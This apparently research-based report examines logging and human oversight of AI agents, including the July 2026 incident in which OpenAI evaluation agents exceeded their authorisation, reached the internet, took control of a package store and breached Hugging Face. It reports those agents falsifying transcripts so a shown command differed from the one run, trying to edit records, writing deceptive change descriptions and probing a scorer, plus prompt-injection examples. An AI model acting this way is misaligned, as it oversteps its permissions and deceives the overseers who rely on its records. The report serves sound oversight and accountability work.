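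For the same reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues want an approval to carry a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, not just the approver's name in a text field. A gateway's own entries can be trusted only if the agent can't interfere with the gateway or with the software that executes the calls.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond what they were authorised to do and gained access to parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is an unusually good test of record-keeping because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside group have described what they found.

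Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had identified the agents. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The same month, METR, an AI safety research organisation that evaluates models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report.

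| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders trace it to the evaluation and leave it running. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal package store, a service that supplies software to agents, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations. |
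| 11–13 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
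| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

Hugging Face was first alerted by software that uses a language model to search security data for signs of an attack. The company detected and stopped the intrusion within days. OpenAI identified the source nine days after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems, and seven days after Hugging Face had cut them off.

The alert that led to this discovery concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the intrusion. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account in its records.

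Attribution therefore depended on identifiers that appeared in both companies' records. A hash chain would not have supplied those identifiers. It might have helped if the companies had disagreed about whose records were genuine, but they compared their findings and worked together.

OpenAI also had relevant information well before 19 July. In late May, one of its teams had observed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The responders on 27 June also knew about the message board. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to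 respond sooner.

A thin record doesn't easily explain this delay. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a log can be evidence for holding someone to account but can't replace the process of doing so. Of the 63 public documents about agent systems it examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 made clear where a person or a rule could stop an action, and only 2 made clear how anyone would repair the damage. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose detailed documents and studied only public ones, so the figures don't show how many companies have such controls. Still, the imbalance fits the June alert, when responders had evidence and judged that they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

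OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own assessment, made with hindsight. It is also unclear how responders would have acted on that alert, given how they handled the one in June.

### What the investigators had to work with

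Hugging Face used AI agents to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters rejected the attack data, so it ran an open model on its own machines. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

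Hugging Face reconstructed those actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, so the count covers only what the company could recover. Logs on a machine that an agent controls are also weaker evidence than logs the agent can't reach. Authentic entries could also be misleading, since Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

METR had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board on the package store, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and METR reassembled them all into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. From these, METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

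The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, although a timestamp is one of the most basic fields in a tool-call log. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them itself and checked its method against exact timestamps for 20 calls.

Many agents had also shared one credential for the package store, so it couldn't identify which agent had written a message. METR instead matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The agents signed messages with names they had chosen, which could be confusing. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name.

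### How complete were the transcripts?

METR tested the transcripts against the board by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, often because a reset of the agent's working environment had wiped the most recent entries. Allowing for these gaps, METR believes it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

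This is a practical way to estimate coverage, which a hash chain can't do, but it works only for actions that leave a trace in both places. Agents also exchanged some information through outside services, and neither that sample nor the message board can show how much. METR's searches of the transcripts suggest that it was a small minority of the information exchanged.

Investigators may receive only part of what a company has stored. During its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added a partly overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result. An auditor who checks every hash in a selected set would confirm that the transcripts are authentic, but couldn't tell from the hashes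 whether the company had selected them fairly.

### Were the entries true?

At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some found a way to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran. The agents had a reason to falsify their records because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

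METR found clear evidence of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but its automated search missed some cases, and a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

A hash chain would not have caught these entries, because they were false before they were hashed. The agents had interfered with the software that executed their calls, so a recorder that relied on that software would have stored the false version. The Flight Recorder's separate fields for the proposed and executed actions would help only if the executed action were recorded from a source outside the agent's control.

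OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it reviewed. The two may be describing different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the agreed scope.

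METR also saw agents try to edit or delete messages and transcripts, but saw none succeed. It can't rule out that some did, because agents had gained administrator rights over the package store by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. If OpenAI had regularly published hashes of the board's contents elsewhere, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages.

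Descriptions that an agent writes for other people need the same caution as its labels. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. An AI system that METR used to analyse the transcripts failed to make clear that the description was deceptive. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of its analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found no case in which the model had lied about the transcripts, but it isn't confident it would have noticed.

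### Why did the agents do it?

The investigators reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. In the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI similarly describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their own task was impossible.

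Hugging Face based its view largely on the agents' actions. METR could also read their reasoning and their messages to one another, which the Flight Recorder would have left out unless they were part of a tool call. This gives METR's explanation more support, though OpenAI had the same material and put more weight on the solutions. Some agents may have wanted both. AI systems had selected and summarised much of the reasoning METR relied on.

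### What incident investigators need

According to Shi and DiFranzo's summary, Ezell and colleagues (2025) specify the logs, system documentation, access and information about tools that investigators need after an agent incident. METR's experience suggests that logs are the easiest of these to hand over.

To interpret the transcripts, METR had to know how the package store worked, including that it didn't isolate its users from one another, and that the scorer the agents were trying to deceive didn't perform the check they expected. METR learned much of this by talking to nine OpenAI researchers and asking follow-up questions. Readers of the published report have less information, because OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

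METR's limited access was the largest gap. It could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure itself. It also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Without the model, METR couldn't do the kind of replay described earlier, for example to test whether an agent would have joined the attack without first reading the message board.

In August, METR still didn't know why a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked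 results. For the most serious ones, it wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

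## Can people make use of a fuller record?

The outside investigators at OpenAI had six days, staff who could answer questions, and AI systems to search the transcripts. A user who returns to a finished task may spend only a few minutes on the record. Experiments so far suggest that more detail alone doesn't help such users judge an agent's work. Arranging the record better can save them time, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them much more accurate.

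### How well people find an agent's mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

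In the second study, the researchers tested three kinds of summary that they had made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's steps. The citation design explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. The specification design showed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
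| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The full record was on the screen in every case, so participants could have looked further. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized those steps most, had the worst result. The comparison is rough because participants did different tasks with each design.

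The third study tested a new interface based on the specification design. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface. The study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such interfaces before relying on them.

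*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied a similar problem with 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, code that failed a visible check, or code with a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

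The email in the sales-report example is a silent failure of this kind. Every row in the log is marked successful, so nothing prompts the user to look at the recipient's address. Adding twenty more fields to each row wouldn't change that unless one of them drew attention to the address.

People also rarely read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents using spot checks and rules of thumb. Much of a full record may also be irrelevant. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents' answers, describes a shopping agent that repeats searches without making progress. The record contains every click and the reasoning behind it, although none of these steps contributed to the answer.

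### Responsibility without the means to supervise

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that the problem lies less with users than with how companies build and deploy agents. Their study for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing coding agents on routine scientific tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. In their account, effective oversight has four components:

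- Knowledge means that users understand what the agent can do and how it is likely to fail.
- Observation means that they can see and interpret its steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as the final output.
- Control means that they can limit its tools, data and actions.
- Timely intervention means that they can pause, redirect or reverse its work before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a user who can't tell that something is wrong has no reason to stop the agent. But a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, and the builders of the systems Passi and Singh observed put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control.

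As a result, users can become what researchers call moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, also points out that a record may contain 47 approvals without showing that the user understood what the approved steps would do together.

In Passi and Singh's example of the workload, Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it.

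A laboratory example also gives good reason to keep detailed records. The team asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the result passed the benchmark's test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached the result.

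These reviewers knew the correct method and had time to compare it with the agent's steps. One of them also used a simple plot to check another analysis, because a walking fly's left and right legs should move alternately. If the plot didn't show this, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. But the plot can still look plausible if the agent has shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when it moves data between programming languages that count from zero and from one.

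The few detailed cases support Passi and Singh's recommendation that builders choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise, but they can't establish how often oversight fails or how many errors the four components would prevent. Passi and Singh also want companies that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop a process or demand a rerun.

### LEDGER: from a claim to its evidence

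Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that does something similar. A reviewer starts with a claim in the agent's final answer and follows links back to the evidence. LEDGER builds the graph in four steps:

1. It copies the session's transcript and uses fixed rules to sort it into Trace Records, such as messages, tool calls and results. It marks any rows it can't interpret.
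2. A language model groups related records into Evidence Nodes. For instance, one node might contain a command and its output, and another a file that the command produced.
3. The model groups these nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases of the task: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and claims.
4. The model adds edges that describe how the nodes are related.

The table shows how the six types of edge could apply to the sales report.

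| Edge | Example |
| --- | --- |
| `frames` | The user's request sets the scope of the analysis |
| `uses` | The agent's first step reads `sales/q4.csv` |
| `produces` | Running `report.py` creates the summary |
| `informs` | The column names in the sales file shape the analysis |
| `checked_by` | A second calculation checks the total |
| `supports` | A table of monthly sales backs the claim that sales rose |

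The agent in the sales run never made a second calculation, so the `checked_by` edge would be missing. A reviewer could see at once that nobody had checked the total, which is hard to notice in a list of calls. The provenance graphs described earlier mostly trace where data came from, whereas LEDGER also represents what justifies a conclusion.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on two sessions with OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. In one, the agent's script for analysing air-quality data failed because a software component was missing. The graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the finished plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the first version passed its tests, the agent added protection against missing nodes and tested that separately. Both parts ended up in one function in the final code, but the graph showed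 which test covered which part.

The evaluation didn't test whether LEDGER makes reviewers faster or more accurate. It consisted of these two walkthroughs, with no outside participants and no comparison with an ordinary log. Given Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results, LEDGER could plausibly make reviewers faster, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

A neat graph could increase misplaced confidence, because a language model decides which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they keep the original records available so that reviewers can check the links. Checking every link would use up some of the time the graph saves.

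A reviewer who starts from claims can also miss actions that don't support any of them. If `report.py` uploads the customer list, the upload doesn't support anything in the sales summary, so a reviewer who follows only the `supports` edges will never reach it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent didn't mention to the user, and point to the evidence for a person to verify. Such a monitor could complement LEDGER by giving the reviewer a second place to start.

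### People outside the log

The customers on that list have more at stake in the upload than most developers do, but they can't see the log and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo argue that records built for developers don't give affected people an account of what happened or a remedy.

Their review of 63 public documents, cited earlier on monitoring and repair, also looked for the limits of an agent's authority and for ways to contest its actions. Only 17 documents clearly described the limits of authority. Thirty clearly discussed effects on third parties, but just one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document was about the general design of AI systems that people can contest, not about a working agent.

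One researcher did the main coding, and no second person coded the documents independently. Many decisions were close. For example, 28 documents received a "partial" rating for ways to contest an action, and another coder might have rated some of them more generously. A few different ratings wouldn't remove the gap between the 37 documents with clear monitoring and the one with a clear way to object. However, 46 of the documents were research papers, which often have little reason to describe a complaints procedure.

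Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of the same record for different readers. A developer might need the full sequence of calls and errors, while an auditor might need the permissions and the policy version. A customer would need to know what the agent did with their data, on what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get any problem corrected. A shared identifier would connect each view to the same action, so the customer could make a complaint without seeing everyone else's data. Shi and DiFranzo haven't tested whether people could understand or use such a view.

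### When records become surveillance

A full record can also harm the people it describes. Besides sensitive content, it shows what employees asked their agents to do and when, which a manager can use to judge them.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Forty-seven said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent mentioned the "Orwellian feeling" that record-keeping created. Another described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

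Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had led to changes in their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes good, with benefits such as better compliance and efficiency. The survey used an online panel and covered algorithmic systems in general, so it doesn't measure how employees react to agent logs. But it does show how surveillance can make the record worse. If employees expect managers to read their prompts, some may write less informative ones or use an agent that the company doesn't log, and the record will cover less of their work.

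### What metadata-only records lose

One reply is to record only metadata, such as the user, agent, tool, type of action and time, and leave out prompts, documents and messages. The delegation record described earlier does this. A metadata-only record takes less space, is easier to search and exposes far less private information. The table compares what an investigator could learn about the sales email with and without the content.

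| Question | Metadata only | With content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent send a message outside the company? | Yes, if the gateway records this | Yes |
| Which address did it use? | Usually not | Yes |
| Did the address come from the supplier's page? | No | Often, by matching the text |
| Would the agent have sent the email without the page? | No | Possibly, by replaying the step |
| Was the sales total correct? | No | Yes, with the sales data |

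Metadata therefore works best for questions about authority and access, but it omits most of what an overseer needs to trace influence or check the quality of the work. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, metadata alone could have helped show which systems the agents reached, but not what they told one another.

Chappidi and colleagues give an example from outside AI agents of deleting data making oversight harder. A British police force used a face recognition system that deleted the images of people it didn't recognise, to protect their privacy. This hindered later attempts to assess whether the system was fair, because the assessors needed the deleted images.

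Metadata can reveal private matters too. If a row shows that an employee's agent opened the sick-leave policy and then searched for employment lawyers, a manager can guess a good deal without reading the conversation. Metadata still needs limits on who can see it and for what purpose.

If the operator stores the content separately from the metadata, it can use the metadata for routine oversight and open the content only after an alert, a complaint or an incident. Shi and DiFranzo recommend keeping records of different kinds of action for different periods, and preserving the relevant evidence once a dispute begins. Those periods are hard to set because people may discover the harm late. If the operator deletes the content after 30 days and a customer learns of the upload after 60, the metadata may show that an email left the company, but the logged instruction from the supplier's page will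 be gone.

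## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

An operator isn't always free to choose what to log or when to delete it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk and sets a minimum period for keeping the logs. These requirements don't apply yet, and they don't mention tool calls. Some guidance and proposals deal with agents directly, but they aren't legally binding.

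### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, which use one in their work. Its definition of an AI system covers software that works with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent clearly meets this definition, but the logging rules apply only if it is also high-risk.

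High-risk systems fall into two groups. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that Annex III doesn't list agents as a category, and infers that most agents fall outside the high-risk rules unless a national authority decides otherwise. But the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so an agent for ranking job applicants can be high-risk without any such decision. The logging rules wouldn't apply to the sales-report agent because it does ordinary office work. That holds even in the version where its script uploads the customer list, although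 data protection law could still apply.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An agent's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and a provider may describe an agent as suitable for almost anything.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start of the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The updated texts of *Article 12*, *Article 19* and *Article 26* give 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

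### Would a tool-call log satisfy Article 12?

Suppose a company sells a version of the sales agent for recruitment. The agent reads job applications, visits applicants' websites, runs a script called `rank.py` and emails interview invitations. It would probably be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main rule on logs. A high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime, and a tool-call log does this. The system must also be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose.

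The table tests a tool-call log against these purposes.

| Event | Why it could be relevant | Would the log show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text on an applicant's website tells the agent to rank her first | Risk | Only if the log keeps full results |
| `rank.py` sends the applications to an outside server | Risk | No |
| The provider adds a tool that can reject applicants | Substantial modification | Only once the agent uses the tool |
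| The rankings become less accurate over time | Monitoring after sale | Only with the rankings and later outcomes |
| A recruiter approves 40 invitations without opening them | Monitoring by the deployer | No |

It is unclear whether these gaps would break the law. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but has no general list of fields. The guide *Record-keeping* also finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record. For the recruitment agent, a log with only tool names and times would be hard to defend because it would contain almost nothing about why an applicant was rejected. A log with full arguments and results would be easier to defend, but the missing upload would still be a weakness.

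The Act is much more specific about one kind of system. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database, the log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Nothing comparable exists for recruitment, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require a recruitment agent's log to name the person who approved an invitation.

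*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that Article 12 already requires more than current logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors when people and AI do high-risk work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The paper's reading of the article's monitoring purposes is reasonable but untested, because authorities haven't begun to enforce Article 12.

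Article 12's logging requirement applies to high-risk agents as it does to any other high-risk system, so Chu's claim that the Act doesn't mandate logging of agents' actions is wrong as a general statement. Chu's discussion of the Act's gaps for agents covers Articles 14 and 15 but not Article 12. A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, because the Act doesn't expressly require enough detail to reconstruct a chain of tool calls and attribute its outcome, and it requires no Article 12 log for agents that aren't high-risk.

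Chu explains that companies may not fill this gap voluntarily because the operator pays for better logs, while much of the harm from poor logs falls on users and outsiders who had no say in deploying the agent.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 concerns what people can do while the system is running. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate:

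- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

A tool-call log might help with the first and third of these, but it can't stop anything, so the overseer also needs a way to pause a call before it runs.

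Chu objects that Article 14 doesn't specify which steps of a 30-step task need human oversight, or how oversight should increase for irreversible actions. That is largely fair. The article does require measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent should have stronger oversight, but it sets no thresholds. (Chu also puts a phrase in quotation marks that doesn't appear in the article.)

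*Article 14 at runtime*, the forum post discussed earlier, reads Article 14 as requiring a decision and a recorded reason for every consequential action, and Article 12 as requiring tamper-evident records in practice. The Act's text contains neither requirement, though both are sensible ways to build an agent. The post's author, who promotes an open-source tool for this purpose, acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture. He also asks whether the bodies that assess high-risk systems expect evidence for each action, session or day, which he calls the largest uncertainty he hears about from deployers.

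### How long companies must keep logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period. An operator that deleted logged content after 30 days, as in the earlier example, could violate the six-month minimum if its agent were high-risk.

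Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The recruitment company would have to keep the agent's record of sending an email, but not the records of the applicant's mail provider. If the agent hands work to another company's agent, each company may hold only part of the history, and these articles don't require a shared identifier to connect the parts.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and they must report serious incidents. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people if an Annex III system makes or assists with decisions about them. An applicant would therefore learn that the company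 used AI, but the article gives her no right to see the log.

### What an EU investigator could demand

The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office considerable power to obtain records. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Office is the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also develops the general-purpose model they run on, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. National authorities would normally supervise the recruitment company's agent if the company built it on another company's model.

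The AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. Its inspectors can copy records and ask staff to explain them, and it can appoint outside experts. Companies risk fines if they supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

METR had much less power at OpenAI, where it could request transcripts but couldn't search for them itself. The AI Office might not have had authority over that incident either, because it arose from an internal evaluation, not a product on the market. A retention order can preserve only what a company has recorded.

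The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply to Annex III systems. That leaves little time to redesign an agent's logs.

### A proposed minimum record

Chu's own proposal is more concrete than anything in the Act. It is a record for each step an agent takes, with 19 fields.

| Field | Content | What it adds to a tool-call log |
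| --- | --- | --- |
| `trace_id` | Identifier of the run | Connects the steps of one run |
| `session_id` | Identifier of the session | Connects runs in the same session |
| `step_index` | Position of the step | Makes a missing step noticeable |
| `parent_step_id` | The preceding step in a branched plan | Separates parallel lines of work |
| `developer_id` | Who built the agent | Identifies who supplied its basic design |
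| `operator_id` | Who configured and runs it | Identifies the responsible organisation |
| `user_id` | Who made the request | Names the person behind the task |
| `agent_id` | Which agent acted | Distinguishes agents that share a tool |
| `abom_hash` | Hash of the agent's list of components | Ties the step to a particular model, prompt and set of tools |
| `prompt_hash` | Hash of the model's full input | Lets an investigator check a saved copy before a replay |
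| `memory_reads` | Identifier and hash of each memory used | Connects the step to earlier sessions |
| `tool_outputs_consumed` | Tool, hash of its output and a trust label | Shows that untrusted text had reached the model |
| `action_type` | Tool call, message, memory write, change of plan or end of task | Covers steps that aren't tool calls |
| `action_payload_hash` | Hash of the action's content | Lets an investigator check a saved copy of the arguments |
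| `reversibility` | Revertible, costly or irrevocable | Singles out actions that nobody can undo |
| `authorization_path` | Who sanctioned this class of action | Shows where the permission came from |
| `cot_hash` (optional) | Hash of the model's written reasoning | Lets an investigator check saved reasoning |
| `reasoning_was_visible_to_caller` (optional) | Yes or no | Shows whether the caller could read the reasoning |
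| `record_signature` | Signature, or proof that the record is in an append-only log | Makes later changes detectable |

Chu calls the component list behind `abom_hash` an Agent Bill of Materials. It would help with incidents such as one involving Postmark, an email service, in which a compromised MCP server secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker for an extended period before anyone noticed. If the server added the attacker's address after receiving the agent's call, the harness's log would show only the intended recipient. A hash of the server's software could reveal that the software had changed, but not what the new version did.

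The schema's hashes protect privacy, but an investigator can't search them for the address in the sales email, so the operator has to keep the content too. The schema also has no separate field for time. Each `trace_id` includes the time it was created, but if every step in a run shares one identifier, that time shows only when the run started.

`authorization_path` applies to a class of action, so it could show that the user allowed the agent to send emails without showing whether they allowed a particular recipient. The schema also has no delegation identifier to separate two jobs that one agent does for one user in the same session. Chu labels one group of fields "action and effect", but none of them records what the action changed. Chu presents the schema as a proposal for engineers to develop and hasn't tested it.

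### Guidance from national agencies

Official guidance specifically for agents appeared in spring 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Interagency AI agent guidance*, says the guidance focuses on systems of several cooperating agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

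The agencies tell organisations to work out what could go wrong and to "establish ongoing visibility and assurance". They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent. The guidance uses the word "must" in places but has no legal force of its own.

This kind of visibility is hard to get from a tool-call log when an agent misuses authority it actually has, as in the sales run with the hidden instruction.

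The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also started a project on agent identity and authorization in 2026. NIST's guidance in this area, including its earlier AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. Chu criticises that framework for assuming that risks appear as separate, identifiable events, when an agent's behaviour may drift over many sessions.

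### What technical standards cover

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security events. It makes it easier to combine records from different products, much as OpenTelemetry's fields do for traces. But a common format can't supply information that the recording software never collected, and it doesn't require anyone to collect that information.

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules build on OAuth and govern access to servers. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) explains why these rules give little information about a single action. A token shows that a program may call a server, and server authentication shows that the program has reached the right one. Unless the application adds further checks, the same token works for every call it permits, whatever the arguments.

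Das proposes to tie authority to one call, in three steps:

1. The model requests a tool. The surrounding software holds the call back and notes the tool, destination, purpose, source of the instruction, number of handovers between agents and type of consequence. It also hashes the arguments.
2. A protected component checks these details against the operator's policy. If they pass, it saves the evidence and issues authority for that call alone.
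3. The component that runs the tool hashes the actual arguments and compares them with the approved ones. If everything matches, it uses up the authority, runs the tool once and records the result.

An agent with authority to refund 12.00 therefore can't refund 1,200.00. The same rules have to cover every other way of achieving the same effect, so that an agent can't avoid them by sending a web request from a shell. Operators could check their logs for high-risk calls that didn't use up an authority.

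This resembles AgentCap's tokens, but with every argument fixed. It might still allow the injected sales email. Das recommends refusing or escalating calls from an unknown source if they involve money, lasting changes, physical effects or control of a network. Communication isn't on that list, so an operator would have to add it or classify the email as a disclosure of data. The proposed data format also doesn't require software to state the source of the instruction or the number of handovers, although the checks rely heavily on both.

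The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard and expires on 28 February 2027 unless someone updates it.

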